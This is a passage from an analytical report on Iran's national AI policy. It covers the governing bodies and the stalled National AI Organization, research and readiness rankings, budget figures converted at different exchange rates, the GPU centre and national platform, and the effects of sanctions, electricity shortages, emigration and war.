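| Body | Role in AI policy | Part in the organization's statute |
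|---|---|---|
| President | Chairs the Steering Council, supervises the organization and appoints its head | Leads the cabinet that approves it |
| National AI Steering Council | Directs national policy | None reported |
| National AI Organization | Organizes and develops the AI sector | Prepares it |
| Vice Presidency for Science | Drafts strategy, oversees the AI Headquarters, sponsors government AI assistants | Helps draft it |
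| Communications ministry | Prepares data; its institute works on computing, standards and testing | Helps draft it |
| Science, health, education and labour ministries | No specific AI duties reported under the bill | Help draft it |
| Planning and Budget Organization | Controls budget planning | Helps draft it |
| Administrative and Recruitment Affairs Organization | Controls civil service posts and structures | Helps draft it |

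The planning and employment agencies may matter most. If the state builds the organization from existing resources, the planning agency will have to take the money from another body's budget, and the employment agency will have to approve the transfer of posts. They could delay the project for months without openly opposing it.

The choice of ministries is also a little surprising. The education and labour ministries would help write the statute, although they had no seats on Raisi's 2023 steering committee. The industry, economy and defence ministries had seats but would not help write it. The newer list suits a policy about skills and jobs, but it omits the industry ministry even though raising innovation in industry is one of the document's seven goals, and the defence ministry even though the military has its own AI plans.

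CISTC's undated notice *Iran's First VP stresses development of artificial intelligence as a strategic priority* mentions another council, the Supreme Council for the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence, in which First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref praised the work of Iranian scientists. He said the government had drawn up a three-year programme, with the long-term aim of ranking first in the region in advanced technologies, and he told the Vice Presidency for Science to put AI at the top of its agenda. It is unclear how this council relates to the National AI Steering Council. They might be the same body, or the government might have set up its own council, as it set up its own headquarters.

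Aref also called for a national division of labour. Hasani Ahangar had complained in June 2024 that Iran lacked one, and the organization was supposed to provide it.

### What existed by the end of 2026

Farajpour and Gunkel concluded that the organization did not exist in practice in July 2026. This finding is directly relevant to their index, which gives each country up to three points on each of eleven indicators, for a maximum of 33. Iran scored 5, compared with 30 for the European Union, 19 for China, and 12 each for the United States and Canada.

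Iran scored zero on six indicators: risk classification, criminal liability, algorithmic transparency, auditing, penalties and international coordination. It scored one point on each of the other five, including independent supervision. It earned the supervision point because lawmakers had passed the article on the organization in October 2025. Farajpour and Gunkel did not give more because the bill was not yet in force and the organization had not been set up. They wrote that a higher score would confuse what lawmakers wanted with the institutions that existed.

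The index measures binding law, so a country can score low and still be good at building AI, as the American result shows. Farajpour and Gunkel weighted all eleven indicators equally to avoid favouring any one. The score for supervision is more useful than the total for assessing the organization.

The score of 5 predates the law. Under their method, bringing the article into force could raise the supervision mark from one point to two, but the third point requires penalties and a named enforcer. They had urged parliament to let the organization license high-risk systems, assess risks, punish violations and hear complaints from users, and to give it enough financial independence to do so. Al-Alam's summary of the law does not include these powers, and a body that starts with other agencies' money will struggle to be financially independent. They also wanted the organization to supervise a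 regulatory sandbox.

Pezeshkian has continued to promote AI, saying on 2 December 2026 that modern technologies and AI could lead to practical measures for raising productivity, according to Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026). But almost three months after he received the law, there was no public sign that he had appointed a head of the organization, that the cabinet had approved a statute, or that the AI Headquarters had handed over any staff.

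## The top-ten goal measured against money, computing power and rankings

The National AI Document does not define "leading", so Iran's distance from the top ten depends on the measure. Iran is a few places short in published research. A British index of government readiness for AI ranked it 91st in 2024, and Iranian researchers have ranked it last among five countries in its region for computing power and investment.

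### Research papers

Iran does best in research. In June 2026 the vice president for science said that Iran ranked between 12th and 14th in the world in AI "knowledge creation", according to Press TV's *Iran ranks among world's top 14 nations in AI knowledge creation* (2026). The phrase probably refers to scientific papers. The claim is believable because *Artificial Intelligence in Iran* (Atwood, 2025), an article in *Iranian Studies*, cites an index compiled by Nature that puts Iran 13th, above Brazil and Russia.

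Iran has lost ground in AI research. Sharif University of Technology's *Iran AI Index 2024*, supported by the vice president's office, draws on more than 600,000 AI publications in Scopus, a database of academic literature. In 2013 Iran produced 7 percent of the world's AI papers and led its region. That share very likely put it in the top ten eight years before Khamenei set the goal. Growth has slowed since 2019, Saudi Arabia overtook Iran in 2022, and the Sharif researchers expected Türkiye to do the same within three years. In 2023 Iran produced 3.2 percent of high-impact AI papers. If "leading" refers to the number of papers, Iran has to regain a position it very likely held in 2013.

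Papers are also a poor guide to the rest of the field. The Sharif team found that few Iranian discoveries become patents and that about 17 percent of Iranian businesses use AI, which puts them at least seven years behind the world average. The team also compared Iran with four regional rivals: Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye and Israel. Iran came last for computing power, investment, and AI law and ethics. It ranked fourth for the number of AI companies, having been second until 2016, and second for software developers, behind Türkiye.

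The computing rank is the least certain of these. The Sharif researchers could not establish how much computing power Iran has, and public sources such as the Top 500 list of supercomputers may miss military or smuggled machines.

### Government readiness

Up to its 2024 edition, the Government AI Readiness Index from the British consultancy Oxford Insights assessed how prepared governments were to use AI in public services. A country's total was the unweighted average of three scores, each out of 100.

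Azam Sadeghzadeh and Alireza Yari (2025), of the communications ministry's ICT Research Institute, examined Iran's result in *تحلیل چالش‌های شاخص آمادگی هوش مصنوعی دولت* ("An Analysis of the Challenges of the Government AI Readiness Index"). These are some of the 2024 scores they reproduce:

| Country | Rank | Total | Government | Technology sector | Data and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
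| United States | 1 | 87.03 | 89.26 | 80.94 | 90.90 |
| Australia | 10 | 76.45 | 86.18 | 56.26 | 86.90 |
| United Arab Emirates | 13 | 75.66 | 83.89 | 59.20 | 83.89 |
| Jordan | 49 | 61.57 | 74.92 | 42.64 | 67.14 |
| Türkiye | 53 | 60.63 | 70.73 | 45.13 | 66.02 |
| Iran | 91 | 43.88 | 26.54 | 38.82 | 66.29 |

Iran scores slightly higher than Türkiye on data and infrastructure in Sadeghzadeh and Yari's own figures, although they write that it does worse than its neighbours on every dimension. Its government score, which covers strategy, regulation, ethics and digital services, pulls its total down. With Jordan's government score and its other scores unchanged, Iran would have totalled about 60 and climbed roughly 30 places, but it would still have been 16 points short of tenth place.

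Iran adopted the National AI Document in 2024, and its government score in the Oxford Insights index fell that year. Sadeghzadeh and Yari partly blame missing data. Some of the databases behind the index have no entry for Iran, and at least one has incorrect information. Oxford Insights usually fills a gap with the average for countries of similar income, but for eleven countries, including Iran, it had no usable average on some indicators and entered nothing. Sadeghzadeh and Yari urged the body responsible for the document to find out whether it was recorded in the index at all.

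Iran ranked between 72nd and 75th in the index from 2019 to 2022, then dropped to 94th in 2023. Sadeghzadeh and Yari concluded that years of national plans had produced no visible gain in the ranking.

For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed the question to how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. They scored 195 countries on 69 indicators under six headings, so a change of rank between the two editions does not by itself show progress or decline. China rose from 23rd to 8th, which they believe is still too low because outsiders can see so little of what its government does. The same could be true of Iran on a smaller scale.

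The new edition also shows how hard it is to reach the top ten. Saudi Arabia, Israel and the Emirates lead the Middle East and North Africa, but for all their spending they rank only 15th, 16th and 19th. The review of the region's progress in 2025 mentions Libya's first generative AI model but no Iranian project.

### Five billion dollars or 83 million

Iran's AI budgets are hard to compare because officials and journalists convert them into dollars at different rates and sometimes get them wrong. The largest figure is around $5 billion, which Iran Daily gave as the National AI Organization's budget at its launch in July 2024. The Tehran Times, which Recorded Future cites, reported 50 trillion rials for "AI operators" in the Iranian year 1403 (March 2024 to March 2025). At ten rials to the toman, that is 5,000 billion tomans, which has the same leading digit as the dollar figure.

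On the open market in mid-2024 a dollar cost roughly 60,000 tomans:

5,000,000,000,000 ÷ 60,000 ≈ $83 million

At the same exchange rate, $5 billion would have been 300 trillion tomans, 60 times the 5,000 billion tomans in the other report. The two reports may not describe the same money, but a mix-up between "5,000 billion tomans" and "5 billion dollars" is much more likely than a real budget of that size. In the 2025 budget bill, the whole Vice Presidency for Science secured 4 trillion tomans, according to Filterwatch.

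Smaller discrepancies come from Iran's multiple exchange rates. The Tehran Times valued the 50 trillion rials it reported at "some $100 million", which implies 50,000 tomans to the dollar. Recorded Future also cites a Supreme Council allocation of 3.5 trillion tomans, which an official notice valued at over $83 million, implying a rate of about 42,000. The match with the dollar figure above is a coincidence. At the market rate, the allocation was worth about $58 million.

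In April 2025 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said Iran was investing less than $50 million in AI, compared with $1.4 billion in the Emirates and about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia, according to Filterwatch. Critics quote this comparison more than any other. The Saudi figure covers digital infrastructure more broadly, and Recorded Future puts the Saudi AI budget at about $2 billion. A minister who wants money also has reason to make the gap look large. But even the lower Saudi figure is about 40 times Iran's.

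Other Iranian figures are of the same order of magnitude as Hashemi's. The 4 trillion tomans in the 2025 bill was worth $40 million to $50 million at that spring's market rates. In January 2025 the National Development Fund agreed to give $15.6 million to AI projects in universities and private research centres, and to lend another $100 million. Sharif University's estimate of total public and private investment so far in infrastructure, data and software is much lower, at about $10 million, possibly because approved loans are not yet investment. Sharif valued the whole Iranian AI market at about 1,600 billion tomans and found that it had shrunk slightly since 2017 after inflation. No AI figure from the budget for the year that began in March 2026 has been found.

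### The GPU centre and the national platform

Training a large model takes thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. CISTC reported that Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, promised the country's most advanced GPU system would be running by May 2025, mainly for private companies and universities. Filterwatch says GPU data centres at Pardis Technology Park, near Tehran, reached a pilot phase that month. Afshin therefore roughly met his deadline, but a pilot could range from a few racks to a large hall, and no chip count is publicly known.

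Nvidia's H100 chip commonly sold for around $30,000 in 2025. At that price, Hashemi's entire $50 million would buy fewer than 1,700 chips, and fewer still if smugglers added a mark-up. According to Iida and colleagues, India's government programme had acquired 38,000 GPUs by the end of 2025, and India ranked 27th in their index.

The national AI platform was the more ambitious project. Sharif University and the Vice Presidency for Science showed a prototype on 15 March 2025, with language and multimodal models, software agents and tools for particular industries. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) describes a schedule of testing, followed by limited access for experts, a public trial and a final release in March 2026. Recorded Future dates the public trial to September 2025.

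No report of the platform's final release has surfaced. It was due within weeks of the airstrike that killed Khamenei, so the war may have delayed it, or the developers may have released it with little publicity.

The platform's developers also said that it used no foreign company's interface and would keep working if Iran lost its internet connection. That would protect users if a foreign supplier cut them off, but the technology could still be foreign. The platform is built on an open-source framework, and a developer can download a foreign model, adapt it and run it on a local server. Part AI, an Iranian company that works with Amirkabir University, has done this with models from Meta and Google. Hossein Asadi, Sharif's representative on the project, said at the unveiling that Iran was not in a good position compared with the region, citing falling research output and slow company growth.

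### Sanctions, electricity and emigration

Sanctions affect chips first. In January 2025 the United States announced new export restrictions on advanced AI processors, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and Iran was already under a broader embargo. Iranian buyers can still get hardware through intermediaries. Atwood cites reports that Simorgh, a supercomputer that Amirkabir University launched in 2021, contains American-made chips, and that some people call it a "black market supercomputer". Smuggling can supply enough chips for a university machine, but it is a much less reliable way to buy tens of thousands of matching chips with spare parts and technical support.

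Iran's response to the chip sanctions is the Sahand project, which aims to make chips domestically, starting with very pure silicon wafers. Using satellite images, Recorded Future found a two-million-square-foot building under construction beside a silica plant in the Sahand area, but the images don't show what the building is for. Turning pure silicon into a modern GPU takes equipment that sanctions also block.

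Electricity is a second constraint. Filterwatch cites a 2025 industry report that identified power supply as the main risk to Iran's place in the regional AI race. The war has probably increased that risk. Iran International later ran a headline saying that the country was entering its postwar winter with a third of its gas capacity lost. Iranian power stations run mainly on gas, so data centres will have to compete with homes and factories for the remaining electricity.

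There is less evidence on emigration. Afshin said talented people needed to be kept from leaving and announced grants of about 15 million tomans a month for doctoral students, worth roughly $200 at the time. Sharif University counted about 3,500 master's and doctoral graduates a year in AI-related computer engineering, a number that had hardly changed despite a wave of student emigration. But that count includes graduates who then leave the country. Businesses told the Sharif researchers that a shortage of skilled staff and poor infrastructure were the two main reasons they had not adopted AI.

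The earlier national roadmap's target of 600,000 specialists by 1410 also looks remote, since ten years at the current graduation rate would produce only 35,000. Short courses could fill some of the gap if the state counted their graduates as specialists, but they would be unlikely to build the home-grown models that the document calls for.

### What the war changed

Two rounds of American and Israeli attacks caused "severe disruptions" at Pardis Technology Park, the home of the GPU pilot, according to Press TV's *Iran's Pardis Technology Park develops over 110 new products despite wartime challenges* (2026). State television had no reason to exaggerate the disruptions in a story about the park's success. The claim of over 110 new products is harder to judge without knowing what they are or who bought them. No public source indicates whether the GPU centre was damaged.

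The war may also have weakened the military argument for reaching the AI frontier. Recorded Future (2026) concluded in July that AI had almost certainly made Iran's cyber operations and propaganda faster and more effective, while its effect on the battlefield was less clear. Iran's resilience came from cheap, deniable methods and did not depend on the most advanced AI. If Iran's government drew the same lesson, it could reasonably spend scarce money on adapting existing models for its security agencies, which would do little to improve its place in international rankings.

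### The official case for progress

Officials can point to diplomacy as well as research. Iran joined the World AI Cooperation Organization as a founding member, as Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported on 31 July. The organization was founded on 16 July 2026 and is based in Shanghai. Iran's Foreign Ministry's *Iran Joins the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the ambassador to China, Abdolreza Rahmani Fazli, signed the founding document and told a Chinese official that Iran wanted to take part in research, applications and writing international rules.

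Membership gives Iran a voice in at least one body of the kind Ali Khamenei feared others would set up without Iran, and it fits the document's goal of working with aligned countries. But the ministry's account contains no promise of chips or money, and a country can join an organization whatever its technical level.

At the end of November, an exhibition of national AI achievements opened in Tehran. Sputnik Iran, the Persian service of Russia's state news agency, said it was meant to show how domestic advances help overcome the limits set by sanctions. Pezeshkian's remarks on productivity two days later were connected with the event. Sales, independent tests or user numbers would be better evidence of progress than an exhibition.

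Recorded Future's 2025 report instead attributes Iran's position to isolation, which cuts companies off from equipment and investors, and to heavy state direction, which discourages those that remain. It notes that officials boasted of having 70 professors at work on AI assistants for ministers, and argues that such projects take researchers away from more advanced work. This is plausible, though the report doesn't show what the professors would otherwise have done. The report also notes that Stanford University's comparison of 36 leading AI countries leaves Iran out, which may reflect missing data as much as weakness.

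Atwood argues that officials present data centres and supercomputers as proof of independence even though the machines depend on smuggled parts and global supply chains. He makes a similar argument about Snapp, Iran's largest ride-hailing company, which officials and development agencies treat as a home-grown success. Two German investors founded it with money from MTN, a South African telecommunications group, and its software manages some 3.7 million drivers who lack secure employment. Atwood interviewed five of them in Tehran in 2023. One could not afford to repair his air conditioning in a heatwave, partly because sanctions had made spare parts scarce and expensive.

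Atwood acknowledges that five drivers cannot represent 3.7 million, and his account of the supercomputer relies on press reports. His argument also weakens the claim of self-reliance more than it weakens the top-ten goal. Saudi Arabia depends on American chips too and has climbed to 15th in the readiness index, although it can buy the chips openly and in bulk.
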